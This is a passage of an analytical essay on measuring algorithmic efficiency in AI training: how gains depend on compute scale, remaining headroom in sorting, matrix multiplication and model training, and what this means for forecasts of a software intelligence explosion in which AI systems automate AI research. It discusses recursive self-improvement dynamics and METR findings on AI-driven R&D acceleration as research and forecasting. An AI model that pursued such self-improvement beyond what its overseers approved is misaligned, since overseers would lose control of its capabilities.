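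Adding the compute figures would help, but it would not completely separate the effect of methods from that of scale. In Davidson's example, effective compute grows tenfold between the two models, measured by the 2025 methods. That growth can be split into a factor of 3.3 from the new methods and 3 from the larger run, or 2.5 and 4. The two splits differ by a factor of 1.33, which arises only because the company changed both methods and scale, and there is no arithmetical reason to credit it to one rather than the other.

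The most deflationary explanation of the 2026 break comes from a LessWrong user, gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and then used its idle compute advantage for several larger runs in quick succession. The date fits the break, and the flat years before it fit Epoch AI's finding about GPT-5. gw presents this as the explanation others should have to beat, without claiming it is certain. If it is right, the steep line reflects a one-time recovery instead of a new rate.

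Another reading is that research itself has sped up, with AI systems doing more of it. The loss record is compatible with that, but it doesn't show who or what found the improvements. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so he doesn't seem to think the 2026 break was that avalanche.

The break might also come partly from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes OpenAI's admission that the held-out dataset is small. A more specific concern is that the tokenizer changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model will have a loss per token about 5% higher, or 0.96 where it was 0.91. Correcting for that would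 show more progress in the flat years and make the later break look smaller. The test text is also all code, so a developer can lower this loss by training on a larger share of code, without improving the model's predictions of other text.

Finally, loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov measured the effect across open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with equal loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether loss was measured on code, web text or other training data, though Ivanov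 is unsure that it applies to the leading companies' models. A rate based on loss would miss about half of the progress at the open-weight frontier.

### What a rate has to name

A usable statement of a rate specifies the performance measure, the text or benchmarks used to measure it, the reference method, the training compute, and the two dates. It also specifies whether that compute is the old method's budget or the new one's, and whether it stays fixed or grows over the period. If the rate covers training after pretraining, the statement should include that too, since the gap between 2-fold and 60-fold a year seems to come mostly from counting that training and from using benchmarks.

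Patel and Han come close to this standard. They report their factors for data and model recipes along with the years, the budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP and the ten benchmarks. Unlike the bare claim that "algorithms improve threefold a year", this lets readers see that the factors describe small models and easy questions, and decide not to apply them to a run ten million times larger.

A company with a series like OpenAI's would have to add each model's compute and the scaling curve of at least one older recipe. It could then report both of Davidson's figures, one at the new model's compute and one at the previous model's. The further apart the two figures were, the more the year's measured progress would depend on the larger run.

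## Is "remaining headroom" well defined without a stated scale?

Headroom is how much cheaper a method could still become. At problem size n, it is

H(n) = cost of the best known method / least possible cost

A headroom of 10 means that some undiscovered method could solve the same problem with a tenth of the operations. Both operation counts change with the problem size n, so headroom depends on n, as the speedup does.

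Remaining headroom is the number of operations the current method uses divided by the fewest any method could use. Researchers can calculate the first number, but for the second they usually have only a lower bound, a proof that no method can solve the problem with fewer than a given number of operations. The true minimum may be well above this bound, so dividing by the bound gives only an upper limit on headroom.

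### Bounded, growing and unknown headroom

Sorting has almost no headroom left when measured in comparisons. Liu gives the standard argument. A list of n items can start in n! different orders, and a comparison has only two outcomes, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2^k orders. A method that always sorts correctly therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons. For a thousand items that is 8,530, and merge sort never needs more than 8,977, so the headroom is at most a factor of 1.05. It is at most 1.025 at a million items and 1.017 at a billion. Without this argument, the obvious lower bound is n, because a method has to look at every item, and that bound would overstate the headroom at a million items as about 19.

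The bound covers only methods that sort by comparing items. Counting sort doesn't compare items, and it needs about 4n steps when they are whole numbers from a small range. For a billion such numbers, that is 4 billion steps, while a method that compares items needs at least 28 billion comparisons. So the minimum number of steps also depends on which operations a method may use and what it may assume about the input.

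When the best known method has a higher exponent than the best possible one, headroom grows without limit as the problem gets larger. Until September 2026, the best known exponent for multiplying two N × N matrices was about 2.371, and OpenAI proved in November that the lowest possible is 9/4, or 2.25. Ignoring constants, the headroom until September was therefore N^0.121, which is about 3 at N = 10⁴, 5 at N = 10⁶ and 28 at N = 10¹².

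Nobody could have calculated those figures at the time, because the best lower bound was only a constant times N². People knew only that the headroom at N = 10⁶ was between 1 and 169. The travelling salesman problem still has this uncertainty, over a far wider range. If the best exact method takes 2^n steps and the only proved bound is roughly the time it takes to read the distances, the headroom at 100 stops is between 1 and about 10²⁶.

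### How many classical problems are already optimal

Liu counts 64% of Sherry and Thompson's 113 families as optimal because the best algorithm and the best lower bound grow at the same rate, which leaves headroom of at most a constant factor. In another 15%, the ratio between the two grows more slowly than n. Together these groups make up 79% of the families, which is the basis for the thesis's claim that over three-quarters of the problems are very close to optimal.

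"Very close" is generous, because ratios of log n and √n both pass this test. At a billion items, a ratio of log n allows at most a 30-fold improvement, while √n allows 32,000-fold. Matrix multiplication would have passed in 2021, when its ratio was about N^0.37.

Li and colleagues gave a third figure in May 2026, writing that Liu's work found around half of the problems to be optimal. Rome and colleagues, a group that shares several members with Li's, had repeated the 64% five months earlier. Neither paper explains the difference, and "around half" may just be loose wording. It could also reflect a stricter standard than Liu's, which accepts lower bounds that depend on conjectures most computer scientists believe. In 22 of the 113 families, the best algorithm and the lower bound both grow exponentially, and for problems like the travelling salesman nobody has proved such a bound without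 assuming a conjecture. If all 22 are among the 64%, no longer counting them as optimal lowers the share to about 44%, so the share is perhaps nearer half for someone who doesn't accept the conjectures.

Edit distance shows that a method can match the best possible exponent and still leave room for improvement. The edit distance between two strings is the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. T. K. Vintsyuk published an n² method in 1968, and in 2015 two teams showed that no method can have a lower exponent if a conjecture called the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Liu therefore counts the problem as optimal. But the 2015 result doesn't rule out savings of a logarithmic factor, and William Masek and Michael Paterson had already achieved such a saving in 1980. For strings of a million characters, log₂ n is about 20.

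Constant factors can matter even more. MILP solvers became about 50 times faster between 2001 and 2020 with no change in the worst-case growth rate, so a table of growth rates would have shown no headroom for them in 2001.

Liu observed that progress on exact algorithms has slowed. About 33% of the existing families got a better growth rate in the 1970s, compared with 7% in the 2010s. Liu suggests that this is partly a sign of success, since researchers can't improve what is already optimal. That seems right for growth rates, but it doesn't cover the gains that the survey leaves out.

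Remaining headroom also depends on which resource is measured. Rome and colleagues found that for 84% of their 118 problems, the algorithm that uses the least memory needs working memory that grows no faster than the input, which leaves little room to improve memory use. For 17% of the problems, no single algorithm has both the best growth in time and the best growth in memory, so a programmer who reaches the best growth in one may move further from the best in the other.

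### Matrix multiplication in autumn 2026

OpenAI changed both the numerator and the denominator of the matrix multiplication fraction within two months. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), a method with an exponent below 2.258 came in late September, the 9/4 result on 2 October, and the matching lower bound on 24 November. The ceilings below ignore constants.

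| Date in 2026 | Best known exponent | Proved minimum | Ceiling on headroom, N = 10⁴ | Ceiling on headroom, N = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | 2.371 | 2 | 31 | 169 |
| 2 October | 2.25 | 2 | 10 | 32 |
| 24 November | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling fell between the second and third rows because OpenAI proved that the remaining headroom didn't exist, not because anyone made matrix multiplication faster.

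The upper bound uses the fact that multiplying polynomials is cheap. The product of two polynomials with p coefficients each has 2p − 1 coefficients, so 2p − 1 multiplications are enough to find it by interpolation, although the school method uses p². A short re-proof in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) asks how large a matrix multiplication one can extract from that job, measured by the steps that the standard method would take. The answer is at least p^(4/3). It is also at most (2p − 1)^(3/ω), where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, because a lower exponent lets the same multiplications do more. So

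p^(4/3) ≤ (2p − 1)^(3/ω)

for every p. Taking logarithms and letting p grow gives 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, or ω ≤ 9/4.

Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, then proved that no combination of the ingredients in this kind of argument gives an exponent below 9/4. A different kind of argument might still have reached 2, but the November paper rules out any exponent below 9/4, whatever the method. If an algorithm beat 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that checks whether the words in a list are all different, until the network was smaller than a separately proved minimum size. OpenAI formalised the exponent in the proof checker Lean.

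The shape of the matrices matters as well as their size. By the results of Amanov and colleagues, multiplying an N × √N matrix by a √N × N one takes about N² operations, compared with N^2.5 for the standard method. The product has N² entries, so the exponent for this shape was already the lowest possible in October, before the November proof.

### What is known of the constants

By exponents alone, the 9/4 method is about 170 times faster than Strassen's at N = 10⁴ and 2,200 times faster at N = 10⁶. Nobody can achieve that speedup yet, because OpenAI's October argument shows that such algorithms exist without constructing one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of the company's October results, notes that the argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size".

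Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied an explicit algorithm at the end of October. Its basic step takes one polynomial that has to be multiplied by c + 2 others and gets all the answers from c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. It does this by subtracting neighbouring polynomials from one another so that most terms cancel when the results are added up. The cancellation leaves a run of zero coefficients in the middle, and the construction fits an additional product into that gap. (The additional product comes out only in part, but the missing part turns out not to matter.) Repeating the step in many variables multiplies the gain. For a given c, the construction reaches any exponent above

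(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

This is 2.69 for c = 3, 2.367 for c = 10 and 2.261 for c = 100, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. The first c that gives a value below the old record of 2.371 is 10.

Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" and its constants enormous, but gives no matrix size. The paper's counts imply a rough minimum. With 2d variables, c^(2d) multiplications yield some larger number w of usable products, but a later step that makes the products independent doubles the work. The construction therefore saves nothing until w exceeds twice c^(2d). At c = 10, this first happens at d = 4, where w is about 243 million, and the matrices must be at least w wide. A square matrix that wide has about 6 × 10¹⁶ entries and takes up about 470 petabytes at eight bytes per entry. The true threshold is higher, since this estimate ignores the extra work from the longer polynomials.

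More modest improvements look closer to practical use. *Simultaneous Matrix Multiplication by Tensor Contraction Aggregation* (Solomonik and Bläser, 2026) gives explicit algorithms of moderate size that compute several independent matrix products together. These algorithms have lower exponents than Strassen's, but still far above the record. Some trade accuracy for speed, keeping only a half, a third or a quarter of the standard method's accuracy in the limit.

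From the other side, the November paper gives a bound for every size, and not only for the exponent. Any method needs at least N^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For small matrices this is weaker than an older bound by Markus Bläser of about 2.5N², which is the higher of the two up to a side of roughly 600. Taking whichever is higher at each size gives these ceilings, in multiplications only:

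| Side of the matrix | Proved minimum | Ceiling for the standard method | Ceiling for Strassen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25,000 | 40 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 million | 360 | 94 |
| 10,000 | 500 million | 2,000 | 340 |
| 1 million | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 63,000 | 4,400 |

The true headroom could be much smaller than any of these. At N = 2 the new formula requires only three multiplications, but Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that seven are necessary, so Strassen's method already uses the fewest possible. The ceilings also leave out additions and data movement, which limit Strassen's method on real machines. For a matrix of side 10,000, we can say only that a practical method might save anything from nothing to a few hundredfold, and can't save much more.

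### The best possible way to train a model

An approximate answer usually requires less computation than an exact one. Li and colleagues found that 35% of their 118 problems have an exact algorithm that runs in time proportional to the input size, and allowing some error raises this to 43%. Headroom therefore depends on how much error the user will accept. Training a language model always involves error, which is measured by the loss. So the headroom in training is the compute that the best known method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the least compute that any possible method would need to reach it.

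Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on that second quantity. There is no counterpart of the n! argument for sorting, so headroom in training is simply unknown, and any figure for it is an estimate. How it would vary with scale is easier to work out. If we put the best possible method in place of the new method in the gain function, and the two share a floor, the headroom is proportional to

C^(1 − b/b*)

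where C is today's training compute, b is the exponent of today's scaling law and b* is the exponent of the best possible one. Suppose that b is 0.093 and that today's methods are a factor of 10 from the limit at 10²² FLOP:

| Exponent of the best possible method | Headroom at 10²² FLOP | at 10²⁵ FLOP | at 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.100 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| 0.125 | 10 | 59 | 340 |

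The last row assumes that the exponent can change once more by as much as it did in the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. Even a perfect measurement at 10²² FLOP would not distinguish these cases. If the best possible method also had a lower floor than today's, the headroom would have no finite value near the old floor.

### Estimates that start from the human brain

Without a lower bound, researchers have looked for an existing learner that does better than today's methods, usually a person. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person becomes an expert with about 10²⁴ operations. A large training run uses far more.

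Two estimates from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, use this anchor. They appear in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, February 2025), a rough note, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, August 2025). Both first estimate how far AI training is from human learning, then how far human learning is from the best possible learning.

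| | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run assumed | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Human lifetime learning | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Gap from the run to human learning | 10⁵ | 10⁴ (range 10² to 10⁶) |
| Gap from human learning to the limit | 10⁴ to 10¹² | 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ |
| Total headroom | 10⁹ to 10¹⁷ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ |

The stated scale here is the size of the training run. Each tenfold increase in the assumed run multiplies the estimated headroom by ten, which accounts for the difference between 10⁵ and 10⁴ in the third row. The February estimate assumed the run its writers expected for GPT-6, and the August estimate assumed a run for a hypothetical system that can fully automate AI research. A recent pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be only 500 times the human figure. The comparison is valid only if the resulting model gets as much useful work out of each operation as an expert's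 brain does, which both estimates assume.

The second gap is a product of guesses about what holds human learners back. Davidson and Houlden list seven:

| Limit on human learning | Possible gain from removing it |
|---|---|
| Too little data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 |
| Little of the data is relevant to the expert's work | 3 to 10 |
| Poor teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Physical constraints on the brain, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 |
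| Differences in ability between people | 3 to 10 |
| A learning algorithm that evolution did not perfect | 3 to 30 |
| Coordination through language | 3 to 10 |

The low ends multiply to about 7,000 and the high ends to about 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden cut the high end to 10¹⁰ because they suspect some double counting. They call the distance to the limits a massive uncertainty. They also note that the total far exceeds any efficiency gain on record, since the largest that Epoch AI reports is about a hundredfold in three years, for matching GPT-2.

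We should expect the largest item on the list to depend on scale. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and, counting one data point a second, sees about 10⁹ data points in 30 years. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a model that large should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or about two million times more data. The gain from correcting such an imbalance varies with compute, as the gain from correcting Kaplan's recipe did.

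Remaining headroom also depends on direction. Davidson and Houlden say that their limits run "upwards", meaning how much better a model could become with training compute held fixed. The limits "downwards", meaning how little compute could produce the same ability, may be much smaller, because no method could train an expert-level system on the compute that GPT-4 uses to produce a single token. This is the same distinction as between a gain at the new method's budget and a gain at the old method's, and it changes the answer for the same reason.

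Yet the gap to human learning is measured downwards, by comparing the operations needed to reach the same ability, 10²⁸ for AI training and 10²⁴ for a human. Davidson and Houlden add it to a gap measured upwards, and the sum is exact only if the gain is the same at every scale. Suppose human learning has a scaling exponent of 0.125 and AI training has one of 0.093. The human method is then 10⁴ times as efficient at a budget of 10²⁴ operations, but would be about 240,000 times as efficient at 10²⁸, which is 24 times more than the sum allows for. If the brain's advantage shrinks with scale, the sum is too large instead. A factor of 24 is small beside a range of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶, but it would matter a great deal to anyone trying to narrow that range.

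### Can a single number do without a scale?

The largest scale now in use may seem the obvious one for measuring remaining headroom, and it is probably the right value of n for a developer planning the next big run. But it doesn't help with comparisons over time. In the last row of the scaling-law table, headroom rises from 10 to 59 as the frontier moves from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP, although no method has been lost and the limit has not risen. A company that reported "more headroom than three years ago" would be right, but the increase would show only that its runs had become larger. The frontier also differs between developers, and specifying it doesn't settle whether the limit runs upwards or downwards.

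A mathematician might prefer to quote the exponent gap, which can be stated without choosing a value of n. For matrix multiplication, the gap was 0.121 before October 2026 and is now zero. The gap shows how headroom will change as problems grow, on any machine, but not how much headroom there is at a particular size. A zero gap is compatible with Pass's constants, with sorting's 2.5%, and with the 340-fold ceiling on Strassen's method at a side of 10,000. The gap's value also depends on the unit of size. If n is the number of entries in the matrix, as in Sherry and Thompson's survey, the 0.121 gap becomes 0.061. The gap can't yet be used for model training because nobody knows the exponent of the best possible method.

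Averaging over the sizes that people actually use keeps the constants and gives one number, but that number depends on the kind of average. For three matrix multiplications with Strassen's method, at sides of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the ceilings in the table above have an ordinary average of 150 and a geometric mean of 81. Dividing the total number of scalar multiplications by the total minimum gives 338, because the largest job accounts for nearly all of them. The ratio of totals suits someone paying the electricity bill, while the geometric mean suits someone who wants to know how much a typical job might improve.

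Computing any of these averages also requires a record of which sizes people use, and those sizes change when methods improve. People tend to sort longer lists when they have a more efficient way to sort, and AI developers have used most of their efficiency gains to train better models instead of training the same ones with less compute. An average over last year's sizes then describes jobs that people no longer run.

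## What does scale dependence imply for AI systems that improve AI software?

Developers now use AI systems for some of the research that makes AI training more efficient. If this research produces AI systems that are better at the same research, progress could speed up even without new chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion. Forecasts of this usually start from how fast efficiency has improved in the past. Part of that improvement came from larger training runs, which AI systems working on a fixed stock of chips would not have.

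### A loop that speeds up or fizzles

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who then improve the software further. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The returns to research, r, measure the balance between these effects as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

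Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. If A is software efficiency and R is research effort, a common version of it is

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra research adds, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. When R and A both grow steadily, the two effects balance and r = λ/β. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1.

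If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and λ is 1, the formula gives:

| r | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for the tenth | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3 years |

At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 55 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such growth is harder to achieve than economic models suggest, because the time each trip around the loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Scale dependence makes that time harder to shorten. On a fixed number of chips, a training run that takes a tenth of the time uses a tenth of the compute, so it loses some of the gain from any method that works best at large scale.

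AI systems are already helping to improve AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI systems doing research probably account for most of the acceleration.

### Estimating r from the past

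Under steady growth, r can be read off two growth rates:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

Research input covers human researchers, compute for experiments, and the compute that runs AI systems doing research. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of spending. They assume that total research input triples each year, because staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. They also assume that efficiency triples each year, based on the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. That gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is exactly the threshold.

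Both growth rates are uncertain. Companies don't publish their spending shares. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research input may now be growing much faster than threefold. The efficiency gain is even less certain, because the published figures depend on the scale and training stages they cover.

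| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | r | Strength of the whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 0.37 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | Anson Ho's guess for all training stages | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The last column uses a stricter condition. The simple threshold assumes that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, but a shortage of human researchers or experiments can limit that increase. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by how much research effort rises for each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index, and by how many points a given rise in efficiency adds. Progress sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

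They estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. For the effect on research, they use a fourfold productivity gain from Claude that Anthropic's engineers reported by early 2026, and the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained since February 2025. Productivity therefore rose about 9% per point, or 0.087 in logarithms, and the product is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still, but they also expect each new point to add more to productivity than the last.

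Scale dependence affects the third quantity as well as r. Nobody has directly measured how capability responds to better algorithms, so Cunningham and colleagues use how it responds to more training compute. This substitution works only if, at every scale, doubling an algorithm's efficiency is worth the same as doubling the compute.

### Why the historical figure may be too high

The objection from scale dependence is that estimates of r from past data are too high for a world with fixed compute. It assumes that researchers measured past efficiency gains while training compute was growing, that part of each measured gain came from that growth, and that training compute would hardly grow during a software intelligence explosion.

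The evidence for the first premise is strong, since training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It may be weaker for the most recent models. *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. According to a reply, this applies only to most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest ones may have used larger runs. If a company's runs have stopped growing, its recent gains aren't biased in this way.

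The second premise is well supported for pretraining, where Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to scale-dependent changes. Davidson illustrates it with made-up numbers in which mixture-of-experts gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. A company that discovered the method at the smaller scale and calculated its value at the larger one would record a fourfold gain. AI researchers with no more than 10²⁰ FLOP for a training run would get only 10% from the same discovery. Reinforcement learning probably behaves similarly, but nobody has measured it well enough to be sure.

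The third premise is true by definition if the explosion involves only software. In practice, better AI also brings in revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in a fuller version of their model. The objection is weaker against a slower acceleration in which compute also grows.

Taken at face value, Forethought's two doubling times (about 7 months along the historical compute trend and 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP) imply that r should be roughly halved. Ho's guess of a tenfold yearly gain would then give an r of about 1.05 instead of 2.1.

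Henry Josephson made a related argument for Epoch AI in May 2025 about how algorithmic improvements are discovered. He suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, and argues that researchers need a lot of compute to find and confirm them. On this view, AI researchers with small experiment budgets would miss the best methods.

### Two measurements of the same year

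Davidson accepts that scale dependence counts against an explosion, but thinks the effect is small, because it depends on how companies measure progress. In his hypothetical example, a company triples its training compute in a year, and the gain from its new methods depends on which year's compute it uses for the comparison:

| | At 2026 compute (3 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | At 2025 compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
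| Efficiency gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| r, if research input tripled | 1.10 | 0.83 |

The calculation at 2025 compute is the right one for an explosion, in which nobody could train the new methods with more compute than the old ones. A company would more naturally do the other calculation, since it starts from the model the company trained. Its result is too high, but far lower than the result of a comparison with methods from a decade earlier.

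The last row is an addition to Davidson's example. Measuring at the larger scale inflates r by about 31%, which hardly matters if the true value is 2 but moves the estimate across the threshold in this row.

Measuring more often reduces the bias quickly. In the example, tripling the compute raises the new methods' advantage by a factor of 1.33. Suppose the same changes in methods and compute arrived in four equal quarterly steps, and the company compared each quarter's methods with the previous quarter's. The two ways of measuring would differ by under 2% each quarter and about 7% over the year. A shorter interval leaves less time both for methods to diverge and for compute to grow, so the bias falls by a larger factor than the interval does.

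### What companies would have to be doing

Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months. That seems plausible, since a company planning a large run has to test candidate methods at several scales anyway, and a 10²⁵ FLOP version of the 2026 model would use only a third as much compute as the model itself. But no company has published its procedure, so the estimated size of the bias depends on that guess.

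The relevant interval is the time between the two methods being compared, which may be longer than a few months. According to gw's account of OpenAI's recent progress, the company applied two years of research at once in early 2026 and then quickly scaled up. If a company compared its new recipe with one from two years earlier, after compute had grown ninefold, the pattern in Davidson's example would make the two measurements differ more than threefold.

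His reply also applies only to figures that companies calculate internally. Most published estimates of r use the threefold rate from Ho and colleagues, which was measured over years of growing compute. Frequent measurement at a company does not correct that figure.

Even a careful measurement at last year's scale could underestimate or overestimate the gain available with fixed compute. The company chose its 2026 methods to work well at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and researchers who knew they would never have more than 10²⁵ might have chosen others and gained more than 2.5-fold. But the measurement could instead be too high, because the company's budget for experiments was probably growing when it found its methods, and AI researchers on fixed chips would not have a growing budget. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how far extra labour can replace experimental compute was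 inconclusive.

Outsiders have little chance of checking this. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman argue for publishing such data.

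### Algorithms that wait for compute

Cunningham and colleagues give a simple model of how far scale dependence could go. Researchers usually assume that capability is C = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. The alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

in which an algorithm helps only while A is below T. With made-up units:

| Algorithms, A | Compute, T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
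|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million |

In the third row, research has made the algorithms ten times better, but capability hasn't changed. AI researchers in this position would make no further progress, however many of them there were, until someone built more chips. In the fourth row, more compute is available, and the earlier algorithmic improvement raises capability all at once.

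The model also shows how researchers could misread the historical record. If A already exceeds T, then capability C is T². A researcher who assumes C = A × T and calculates A as C / T gets T, and concludes that algorithms improved exactly as fast as compute grew. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the researcher would find a 4.1-fold yearly gain from algorithms even if nobody had discovered anything.

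This is an extreme case, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it leaves out better data and component changes whose gains stay about the same across scales. They also offer a counter-argument. They suggest that researchers looked for methods that favour large scale because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. AI systems told to improve themselves on fixed compute could do the same, so rapid progress might still be possible.

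Anyone can partly test how well AI systems would do at this by giving them a small training task and measuring how much they improve it. In one METR test, published in July 2026 and described in the same paper, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more at roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and models have improved since, so the result is a weak guide to what newer systems could do. Still, it suggests that small-scale improvements aren't necessarily plentiful when compute is fixed.

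AI systems may also speed up only the parts of training that take little compute to test. If two parts of a training run each use half the compute, eliminating the compute for one only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Checking a method that helps only at large scale takes a lot of compute, so AI systems may be slowest to find the kind of gain that has historically been largest.

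### Whether the corrections cancel

Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho said he thinks software efficiency improves about tenfold a year rather than threefold, which makes an explosion more likely. He expects this to raise r several-fold, but r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain, so it would only about double if research input were unchanged. He also considered scale dependence, which makes an explosion less likely. Ho calls the net effect unclear, though he came away thinking an explosion less likely than he had before.

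His main reason is that if innovations that greatly improve performance at the same compute were easy to find, people would probably have found them already. He grants that a very large number of very capable AI researchers might find them anyway, and he gives roughly a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

Better data could weaken the objection, because its gains may not need larger runs. Ho suggests that building better reinforcement learning environments might be enough for an explosion. Patel and Han's small-scale finding that better data contributed more than better model recipes fits that idea. But they covered only pretraining, and the value of filtering seems to shrink with scale, so their finding is limited evidence about reinforcement learning environments.

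GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli, models an explosion that requires AI systems both to take over more research tasks and to do their existing tasks more efficiently. Progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. Tadepalli estimates that AI systems are probably taking over tasks fast enough, but that efficiency progress is right at the threshold. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulated cases, and uncertainty about efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other parameters combined. Because the central estimate is so close to the threshold, correcting even a bias of the size in Davidson's example could change the result.

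### Methods that nobody has found yet

All these corrections assume that future research will resemble past research except in how much compute it uses, an assumption Forethought questions. If most improvements worked equally well at every scale, researchers would be drawing from one pool of ideas, and the historical rate of progress would be a fair guide to what was left. But if improvements depend on scale, each level of compute opens a new pool, and past discoveries are a poor guide to what it contains.

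If an explosion began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, AI systems might find many methods that were useless at 10²⁷. So someone who comes to believe in scale dependence could reasonably raise their estimate of an explosion instead of lowering it. Forethought thinks larger scales probably offer more room for improvement, partly because the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet humans can do many things no other primate can.

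The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. New pools could also be poorer than the old ones, so the argument alone widens the range of possible outcomes without shifting its centre. The comparison with primates suggests that a larger learner can do more, but not that there are more ways to improve its learning method at a fixed size. The argument does imply that the answer may depend on when research is automated, since progress by the same AI researchers could stall at one level of compute and accelerate at another.

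### How long a cap on training runs would last

Some proposals for international agreements would limit the size of training runs. One, cited by Forethought, recommends a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a cap becomes less effective as methods improve, because each year developers can train a more capable model within it. According to the proposal, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so it also recommends restricting algorithm research, which it acknowledges is controversial.

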